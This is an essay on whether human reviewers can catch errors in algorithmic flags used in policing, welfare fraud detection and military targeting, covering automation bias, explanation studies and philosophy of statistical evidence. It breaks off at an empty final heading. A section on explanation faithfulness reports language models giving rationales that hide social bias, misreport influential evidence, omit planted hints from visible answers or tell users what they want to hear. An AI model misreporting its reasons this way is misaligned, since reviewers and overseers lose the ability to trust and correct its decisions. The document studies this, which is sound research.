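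Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for accepting advice that fits a stereotype and discounting advice that does not. Two experiments tested this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants showed no general tendency to defer to an algorithm, but they were inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

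When a system flags a person, this kind of bias may be more dangerous than blind trust, because the reviewer feels she has used her own judgement. The Chicago commander who assumed nearly everyone with a score was a gang member or associate would not have been surprised by a high score for a young man from a gang neighbourhood. A detective who already has a hunch about a man can take a face recognition match as proof.

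### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The best field evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at the child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave them an unexplained score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, based on public records. Because of the fault, some of the records reached the model as zeros, so some scores were wrong. Researchers could not ethically have caused these errors on purpose, but the fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced.

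The new tool changed which reports the workers investigated. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of those that would have scored highest, and afterwards 71 per cent. But they did not follow it blindly. Among reports displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect. When social workers followed up the underscored reports, they took on more than half of the families for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

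The workers did less well with scores that were too high, which are the closer parallel to a false positive. At most levels they showed no clear sign of spotting these errors. They did better at the very top, where the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory" and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with this label, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Some investigations of mistakenly labelled reports will have been justified, because a family can be at risk without reaching the model's highest band.

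De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could resist a score that came without reasons because they had heard the call and had the access and time to look up the underlying records, which were correct even when the model had misread them. They had also learned the job before the score existed. Workers who start with the score might never acquire that skill, and the study cannot show how they would do.

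Someone reviewing a flag on a suspected militant may have none of these advantages, though an analyst with her own sources and several hours would have most of them. The difference in Allegheny County came from being able to find out whether corroborating evidence existed.

### VioGén in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess how likely a woman who has reported her partner or former partner is to suffer violence again. The level of risk determines the protection she gets, and officers may overrule the automatic result. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept that result in 95 per cent of cases. Ten years later, officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times for an investigation that The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*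 (2024).

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, concludes from the 95 per cent figure that officers are leaving the decision to an algorithm. They may be, but the figure alone doesn't establish this, because careful officers would produce the same figure if their own assessments matched the algorithm's in 95 per cent of cases. It would be more useful to know, as in Allegheny County, whether the scores that officers changed were mostly wrong.

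Many reassuring scores turned out to be wrong. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8 per cent of the women at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those at "low" risk reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scored negligible or low. An officer could have raised the risk level in each of those 55 cases. But if most of the women assessed get low scores, many of the killings will fall in that group even if the scores are informative. Nobody knows how many women the officers would have protected by judging for themselves.

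Published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, according to a criminologist in The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), though critics object that the researchers also work on the tool with the government. Spain announced an overhaul in early 2025. StopVAW's *Spain* (2025) reports that the new version no longer classes any woman as at "no risk" and requires more detailed information from the police. These changes should improve the information used to produce the score, but they don't ensure that anyone questions the result.

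### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how much they resembled earlier ones that officials had classed as incorrect. The model approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest scorers to a civil servant, who could label them fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), citing the Dutch data protection authority, reports that this civil servant received no information about why an application had scored so high.

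The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The model gave applicants without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score. The government told Amnesty International that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejects that argument, with good reason, since the model treated citizens and non-citizens differently.

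There are no figures for how often the reviewers disagreed with the model, so the scandal can't be treated as proof of automation bias. The reviewers may also have found something wrong in many of the files, because the rules were so strict that officials treated a missing signature or a late payment as fraud. A reviewer searching a family's paperwork for the reason behind a high score will quite often find such a slip. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave them a motive to believe the flag. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and a reviewer who had seen only the score could hardly have told them why the model had picked them out.

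### Time pressure, workload and a good record

Checking takes time, and people under pressure do less of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. The 9,000 adults who identified aircraft also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit (seven seconds instead of ten) and better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to time. Because both limits were so short, the results also can't be used to compare a hurried reviewer with one who has hours to check.

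A heavy workload has a similar effect. An officer who spends an hour on each flag gets through eight in an eight-hour shift. If 80 arrive, she has six minutes for each, and she will stop doing whatever takes longest, such as requesting the original record or asking another agency. The 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described would leave no time for such checks.

People check a system less when it has a good record, so better software may not solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of earlier research which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate advice than with advice of varying quality. If 98 flags in 100 are correct, a reviewer can check for days and find almost no errors, and each fruitless check gives her less reason to make the next. Trusting such a system is mostly rational, since trust becomes bias only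 when it exceeds the system's accuracy. But she then becomes least attentive when the remaining errors are hardest to find. People do lose trust in an algorithm when they repeatedly see it make the same mistake, but a reviewer of secret flags may never learn which ones were wrong.

Long use may also weaken a reviewer's independent judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI made its typical errors just as often after the researchers took it away. They also applied its bias to ambiguous cases. A reviewer who has spent months with a system may therefore agree with it partly because she learned from it what to look for.

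Small differences in wording might matter as well. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a target-marking task in which the software never gave reasons. People distrusted it most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is. The researchers suggest, after the fact, that "thinks" may have prompted people to ask why, while a report that the software had already "marked" the target was easier to accept at face value.

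Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overreliance on AI. They propose testing such measures on graver decisions, for example by making people deliberate before they see the advice, or by showing it only on request. If a reviewer wrote down her own assessment before seeing the flag, a supervisor could also see how often the flag changed her mind.

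### From the laboratory to an arrest or a strike

No experiment can reproduce the decision to kill someone. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. Their participants had no training in identifying threats. The West Point cadets had military training but no combat role in the study, and they earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. In all these experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than anyone would knowingly accept in a system put into service. Real reviewers may have better reason to trust the advice, and so may check it even less.

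The experiments also test one person alone with a screen, whereas a police officer or an analyst works for an organisation that tells them how to treat the flag. An officer who treats Lavender's decision as an order, as Abraham's sources said they were essentially asked to do, is obeying a policy, so we can infer nothing about his psychology from his approval. *What is Human in Judgment?* accepts this point and blames senior commanders in such cases. Training in automation bias would not have helped such an officer much, because he might already have seen that the check was worthless. Similarly, the Chicago commanders who made little use of the police list probably lacked instructions, and were not necessarily averse to algorithms.

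Participants in the drone experiment were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies, which the researchers attributed to reluctance to kill even in a simulation. But organisations can push people towards acting. The demand for more targets in Abraham's account is an extreme case, and a detective with an unsolved crime or an immigration officer with a quota has a milder incentive of the same kind. None of the experiments gave participants a reason to want the flag to be right.

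## Would giving reasons make the reviewer a better check?

Showing a reviewer why the system flagged a target could help her catch its mistakes and give her better grounds for accepting its other flags, but explanations tend to make people accept more of a machine's advice, including the wrong advice. This is the usual result across many studies, mostly of tasks far removed from policing or war. The exceptions are mostly cases in which the explanation made the answer easy to check.

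### Five kinds of explanation

An explanation, in this research, is anything a system displays to account for its output. Suppose that the system behind record 40-2291 looks for people who help smugglers, and that it gave a man a score of 87 when the threshold was 80. The reviewer might see any of these (all invented):

| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Weighted factors | Shares an address with a convicted smuggler, +40; changed phones three times this year, +30; frequent calls across the border, +17 |
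| Similar cases | Of the five past cases most like this one, investigators confirmed three |
| What would have changed the result | With one phone change instead of three, the score would have been 67 |
| Links to the evidence | The entry in the tenancy register that names both men, dated 4 March 2024 |
| Written rationale | "His repeated changes of phone and his ties to a known smuggler suggest that he is helping to move goods." |

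Not all of these give her reasons. The similar cases contain facts about other people, and the rationale turns facts about the man into an argument without giving their sources. Most experiments have used weighted factors, often shown as highlighted words in a text.

### More agreement, but few errors caught

Early experiments looked encouraging because people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and about 75 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When an AI is that much better than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their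 scores, even if they don't understand its reasons.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent with the answer and confidence level, and 88 per cent with an explanation as well. Explanations brought no significant benefit in the other two tasks either.

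These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The result on the logic questions is more worrying because the researchers wrote those explanations themselves, including a plausible argument for each wrong answer. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes unaided.

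Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities tested a task closer to flagging a person. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short tables of facts about individuals and asked them to predict whether each person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw a rationale the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationales made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral rationale than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits what Bansal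 and colleagues found.

Results from police officers are no better. The Dutch officers in *‘Just like I thought’* chose where to cut off fleeing suspects after software recommended one of two places. About half the time, the software added an explanation, for example that robbers often flee by the highway. The explanations had no significant effect on how far the officers trusted the advice, though with 124 officers and 294 decisions, the study could have missed a small effect. The explanations were also general remarks that an experienced officer would already know, so they gave the officers nothing to check.

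*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a test of written, visual and combined explanations for predictive policing, with retired officers and members of the public. The combined version increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. Two researchers from the Dutch study later wrote a chapter with a colleague on what the field's findings mean for law enforcement, *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025).

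Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered correctly 37 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. After they read its explanation, their accuracy was 49 per cent, but their confidence had risen. Judging by its statistics, the experiment had only about 27 participants. A meta-analysis cited by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that AI advice improved people's performance and explanations added nothing further. In their own experiment, on used-car prices, explanations did improve accuracy. However, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so people could have gained simply by agreeing with it more often.

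### Mazes and the cost of checking

Some researchers attribute these results to a general human tendency to avoid effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that most explanations do not make checking easier. For example, reading a long argument about a passage may take as much effort as reading the passage itself.

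They tested this with 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong answer. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50 and very tedious to solve by hand, it reduced how often they did. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because matching the words to the maze was hard. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

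This is good evidence that explanations can help, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. Every wrong answer came with a visible error in the explanation, whereas an AI may flag the wrong man and still list accurate facts about him. The payment result also matters outside the laboratory, because a reviewer whose superiors want more targets gains little from finding a mistake.

### What it would take to verify a flag

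Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with beer reviews, turned such findings into a general argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If you ask an AI where Albert Einstein was born, and it answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, you can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if you ask whether a film review is positive, and the AI says yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, you can't verify the answer from the highlight, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. You would have to read the rest of the review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save you.

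Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies. They judged that in five of them the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the human and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests after the results were known, which makes a pattern easier to find.

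A reviewer can check some flags against other evidence. If software identifies a man at a checkpoint as a wanted person, an officer can compare his fingerprints with those on file. If a database lists a building as a naval facility, a recent photograph may show that it is a school, as one would have in Minab.

Membership of an armed group is much harder to verify. A captured membership roll might establish it, but frequent phone changes and a shared address do not, since many people unconnected to any armed group also change phones often and share an address. A reviewer could confirm every fact of this kind and still not know whether the man was a militant. No document could verify a forecast like Chicago's in advance. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether an offender will reoffend, which depends partly on chance and on circumstances that nobody recorded.

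Reasons are still useful for such flags, because a reviewer can often show that a reason is false even when she cannot show that the flag is true. Suppose she opens the tenancy register and finds that the smuggler moved out two years before the man moved in. Without the 40 points for the shared address, the man's score is 47, far below the threshold. He may still be helping smugglers, but she doesn't have to settle that to reject the flag. If she had been given only the score, she would have had to investigate him from scratch to find the mistake.

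This kind of check finds errors in the records but not in the model's assumptions, such as the idea that changing phones is suspicious. It also fails to clear an innocent man whose records are all correct. How much it would help depends on how many false positives come from bad records, and no agency has published that figure.

### Getting the reviewer to look

Even a reason that is easy to check doesn't help if the reviewer ignores it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think harder, in an experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds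 or press a button to ask for help.

The three measures worked about equally well, so the study does not show that deciding first is the best of them. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. With the measures, those figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People who worked on the same meals without any AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so the measures recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

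They also did not raise accuracy across all the meals, counting those with right advice as well as wrong. That may be acceptable for a reviewer of flags, because her main job is to catch false positives. But Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an agency that chose its software by user ratings might well choose the wrong one. The measures also take time, and a 30-second wait is longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each target.

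### When the rationale is not the cause

Written rationales can also misrepresent how the model produced the flag. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow from what came before, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models may invent things or tell users what they seem to want to hear, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

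Experiments have found that language models' explanations can misstate what influenced their answers to questions about people. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) changed details in the questions to find out which ones affected the answers, then compared these with the details the models mentioned. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some misreported which evidence had affected the answers to medical questions.

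Newer models do better in some respects. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would resign. Their test starts from the idea that if an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other models made such predictions with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

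(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers were right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, the score would be 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations contained real information about how they decided. But in about 6 to 9 per cent of the larger models' cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men.

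The explanations also helped observers more when the model that made the decision wrote them than when another model did, even a stronger one. This matters for flags because an agency might well use a conventional model to calculate the score and a language model to write the explanation beneath it. Unless the language model receives an accurate account of the calculation, its explanation will be a guess.

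Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and some of the missing information may be there, where the reviewer never sees it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints in questions, the models acknowledged them about 87.5 per cent of the time in their private reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of the time in the visible answer. An auditor who could read the private reasoning would therefore learn more than a reviewer who saw only the answer, though even the private reasoning left some hints out.

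Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets someone verify the answer. If a rationale leads the reviewer to conclusive proof that a man is a smuggler, it hardly matters that the system flagged him for a different reason. But conclusive proof is rare, and an unfaithful rationale can hide a fault that affects thousands of people. With the Dutch benefits model, for instance, rationales that cited a missing signature in each file could have kept anyone from noticing that non-citizens got higher scores.

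### Which explanations support checking

Links to the evidence are the most useful of the five kinds for checking, if the reviewer can open the original record and has time to read it. A link to a summary written by the same system adds little.

Weighted factors can help her decide where to look, but only if each comes with its source and date. Without those, "+40" is just a smaller score. A statement of what would have changed the result also helps, because it identifies the facts the flag depends on. If the man would fall below the threshold without his phone changes, she should check those first. The agency can also test such a statement automatically by changing the fact and running the system again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that when language models write these statements about their own decisions, larger models are more often right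 about what would change the result. However, Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from size among the leading commercial models.

Similar cases can give the reviewer a rough idea of how often such flags are correct, if someone reliably established what happened in them, but not whether this man is an exception. A written rationale without sources is the kind of explanation most likely to persuade her without helping her check the flag. It would be safer if every statement in it linked to a record, and safer still if it also had to include whatever counts in the man's favour. The evidence for that last requirement is only suggestive. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for the second most likely answer. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

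Reviewers should be especially wary of agreement between assessments from the same system. In the used-car experiment, some of the 240 participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical specifications, as well as the overall verdict. Mishra and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was right equally often whether the two assessments agreed or not. People still followed the AI more when the assessments agreed, and took no notice when they disagreed. A reviewer who read "phone data and travel data both indicate a match" could easily react the same way. She might take the agreement for corroboration, although both assessments came from the system that produced the flag. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling the user what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

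## Is it wrong to act on a flag without reasons, and who is to blame if it is mistaken?

Explanations often fail to help reviewers catch mistakes, so perhaps a reviewer could do without them if the system rarely made mistakes. Suppose a system flags people without giving reasons, and someone has properly established that 99 per cent of its flags are correct. An analyst who gathers her own evidence picks out the right person 95 per cent of the time. If each picks out 1,000 people, the system misidentifies ten and the analyst 50. Anyone who still prefers the analyst has to explain why having reasons justifies harming 40 more innocent people.

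### Why reliability might be enough

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a view they call computational reliabilism. They hold that a person is justified in believing the result of a scientific computer simulation if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true results. Simulations run through far more steps than any human could check, so if scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost nothing that a simulation produced. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine produced it by luck.

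They require evidence of reliability, which can come from testing whether the program correctly carries out the underlying model and whether its results match the world, from finding that quite different models agree, from a record of past successes and failures, and, more weakly, from expert knowledge. A researcher who relies on one of these must also have reasons for thinking it is a good test.

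Doctors already act without full explanations. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Their justification was that patients got better. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons once removed as much of the breast as possible from cancer patients because a theory predicted that this would prevent recurrence, but trials later showed that the theory was false. By the same reasoning, a hospital that chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because it is easier to explain will harm some of its patients. The police have a precedent too, since courts may accept a trained drug dog's alert as grounds for a search even though the dog gives no reasons.

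The medical argument is strong because a trial records what happens to every patient. The reported spot check of Lavender's list was nothing like a trial, and it is weak support by Durán and Formanek's own standards. Patients also usually consent to treatment meant to help them, whereas a flagged person bears the harm for other people's benefit.

High accuracy does not satisfy every reliabilist either. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the view to machine learning and discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported about 95 per cent accuracy. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had evidently found some difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still calls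 it unreliable. He argues that developers can manufacture accuracy by choosing the data and settings, and that no level of accuracy could justify believing someone is a criminal because of his facial features alone. That verdict seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. The definition seems to need a further requirement, that what the system measures is related to what people infer from it.

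Even a rare mistake can be terrible. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single egregious error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* responds by looking for conditions under which people should suspend or revise their trust. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch because it reused software from Ariane 4 that could not store the newer rocket's higher velocity. The software had worked well on Ariane 4. A system that picks out militants accurately in peacetime could fail in a similar way once a war makes thousands of people flee and swap phones. Durán also notes that a face recognition error matters less when other evidence, such as DNA, decides the case. A reviewer who acts on a flag alone has no other evidence to guard against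 an error.

### Ninety-five pellets out of a hundred

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether a court should find against someone on statistics alone. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines two men, Tice and Simonson, who independently follow Summers on a hunting trip, each meaning to kill him. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell who fired it, but the probability that Tice did is 95 per cent. In a survey that Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges put the threshold for "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95 per cent or lower. Yet she expects her readers to feel uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder on this evidence, although he is plainly guilty of attempted murder.

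Courts convict on eyewitness testimony that may well be less reliable than this, so the number cannot be what troubles people. Thomson suggests that they are troubled by the lack of what lawyers call individualized evidence, which she takes to be evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. Suppose only Tice's pellets were plated with copper, and a doctor found copper in the wound. If Tice fired the fatal pellet, that would explain the copper, but not why he fired 95 pellets, since he would have fired just as many if one of Simonson's had hit instead.

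A jury that convicted Tice on the numbers alone would be right only by luck. Thomson compares it with a jury that cannot agree and tosses a coin. Even if the defendant is guilty and deserves his punishment, the jury that tossed the coin has imposed it unjustly. She thinks a just conviction requires something like a guarantee, and that the worse a mistake would be, the surer people must be that they have one. For example, if you ask me whether there is chicken in the fridge, I can say yes because I put some there this morning, but if my being wrong would cause you a terrible loss, I ought to get up and look.

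Some bare flags would meet Thomson's requirement, but the reviewer can't tell which. Suppose a man scored 87 because a militant commander kept calling his phone with orders. His being a militant explains the calls, and the calls explain the score, so the flag is individualized evidence even though it arrives as a number. It is rather like the word of a witness who recognises someone but can't say how. If he scored 87 because of his age and neighbourhood, the flag is like the count of pellets. The reviewer sees the same 87 in both cases, so when a mistake could kill the man, under Thomson's rule she should investigate further.

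It is still unclear why courts should want a guarantee if it does not make their verdicts more accurate. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, try to answer this with an example in which 1,000 people are in a stadium but only ten bought tickets. If a court convicts John of gatecrashing because he was there, it has a 99 per cent chance of being right, but it would have convicted him even if he had bought a ticket. They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A conviction based on a video of John climbing the fence is sensitive, because if he had bought a ticket there would probably be no such video.

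Enoch and colleagues deny that sensitivity should matter to the law for its own sake. They ask which legal system you would choose for your children, one that convicts only on the better kind of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think it would be a kind of fetishism to choose better evidence if it meant more wrongful convictions. They think the law should instead consider the incentives it creates. If John knows that the court will convict everyone in the stadium, a ticket won't protect him, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one instead of climbing the fence.

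The incentive argument works well against the first version of Chicago's list, which gave a man little reason to change his behaviour because he could not undo the killings that had raised his score. The argument is weaker against a flag that depends on what a person has recently done. It is no objection to a system that is more accurate than the alternatives and leaves incentives intact, so Enoch and colleagues would probably choose the 99 per cent system over the analyst in that case.

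Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against the legal scholar Michael Pardo, who thinks that what matters in law is instead safety, roughly whether a finding could easily have been false. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics can be enough for a conviction. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts already accept them in some lawsuits over harmful substances. Lee‐Stronach (2024), in *Just probabilities*, uses Thomson's causal analysis to argue that legal standards of proof are simply thresholds of probability. An agency that wanted to act on scores alone could therefore find respectable philosophical support, provided that its scores were accurate probabilities.

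### Betting on someone's guilt and blaming him

Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, clarifies what a high probability permits. You leave a seminar room and return to find that someone has stolen your phone. Only Jake and Barbara were there. Suppose you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The chance that Jake took it is then 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and if you had to bet, you should bet on him. But if you accused him, he could fairly protest that your evidence is only about men in general. Now suppose instead that men and women steal equally often, and that a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says she saw Jake take it. The probability is slightly lower, at 90 per cent, yet you may now believe that he did it.

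Buchak concludes that confidence and belief respond to different features of the evidence, and that blaming someone requires belief. Even if 99.9 per cent of the people in a group steal, nobody may blame a member for stealing on that basis alone.

A score can therefore justify spending an hour on someone's file, which is a kind of bet, but it is a poor basis for an arrest, which is an accusation. Buchak thinks people feel torn about cases in between, such as a shopkeeper who watches a teenager more closely, and the police visits in Chicago were probably such a case. Her argument is weaker in war, because a soldier can shoot an enemy fighter without blaming him. Thomson's point about the size of the possible loss is the more serious objection to a strike based on a score.

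### Reasons owed to the person flagged

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to understand how institutions make decisions about them so that they can plan ahead and contest mistakes, which she calls informed self-advocacy. By this argument, the Dutch tax authorities would have wronged the parents they accused of fraud even with a much better model, because the few innocent parents would still have had no way to show the mistake. The argument is weaker during a covert investigation, when an explanation would warn the suspect, and an explanation comes too late for a man killed in a strike. His family or a court could still demand one afterwards, but the army could give it only if somebody had recorded the reasons.

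In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group, but kills only lawful targets. His motives still make what he does morally wrong in some way. They argue that an autonomous weapon has a similar defect, because a machine cannot act for moral reasons.

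A human reviewer can act for the right reason even when the system doesn't explain its flag. If she has good grounds to trust the system and approves a strike because she believes the man is a fighter, she is acting much as she would on the word of a trusted colleague. If she approves flags to fill a quota, or because her superiors treat them as orders, she is not acting for the right reason, and the objection made against machines applies to her as well.

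None of these arguments shows that acting on a flag without reasons is always wrong. In practice, the most serious problem is that the reviewer usually cannot tell whether her system is one of the rare ones that deserve such trust.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people who cause harm, such as by acting on a mistaken flag, deserve blame only if they had enough control over the harm and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because a factory mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge.

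The reviewer controls whether the army attacks this man, since nothing happens unless she accepts the flag. But if she has 20 seconds and no reasons, she has almost no influence over whether the army attacks the right people, because she can reject flags but can't tell which ones are false positives.

She also doesn't know that this particular man is innocent. But if she knows the system's precision, she knows roughly how many innocent people she will approve as targets. At 90 per cent precision, a reviewer who accepts 50 flags a day will on average accept about five false positives. She can't call these mistakes unforeseeable, even though she couldn't have known whom they would harm.

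### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that the manufacturer or the operator is normally responsible for what a machine does, because they can predict and control it. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, they may no longer be able to do either, so it would be unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine instead.

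In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied this to war using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make choices they did not intend, the commander never ordered the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish an aircraft. Sparrow believes that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

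In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that we hold people responsible in several ways, one of which is to demand that they justify their choices. People who deploy a system they cannot fully predict have made a choice, and others can ask them to defend it.

Tigard's reply is convincing about answerability. We can also hold more people answerable for a bare flag than for what Sparrow's aircraft does, since somebody chose the threshold and somebody accepted the flag. A commander could have known the error rate, just as someone who fires into a crowd knows that he will probably hit somebody. He therefore can't excuse himself by saying that nobody could have predicted one man's score.

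But a good answer can clear a person of blame, as it does for Duff's driver who swerves to avoid a child. A commander who had tested the system well, insisted on corroboration and still killed an innocent man might have such an answer. Anyone who feels that somebody must deserve blame for the death will still see a gap, but the same gap appears when careful people make mistakes without any machine, so it is hardly unique to AI.

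### When ignorance is no excuse

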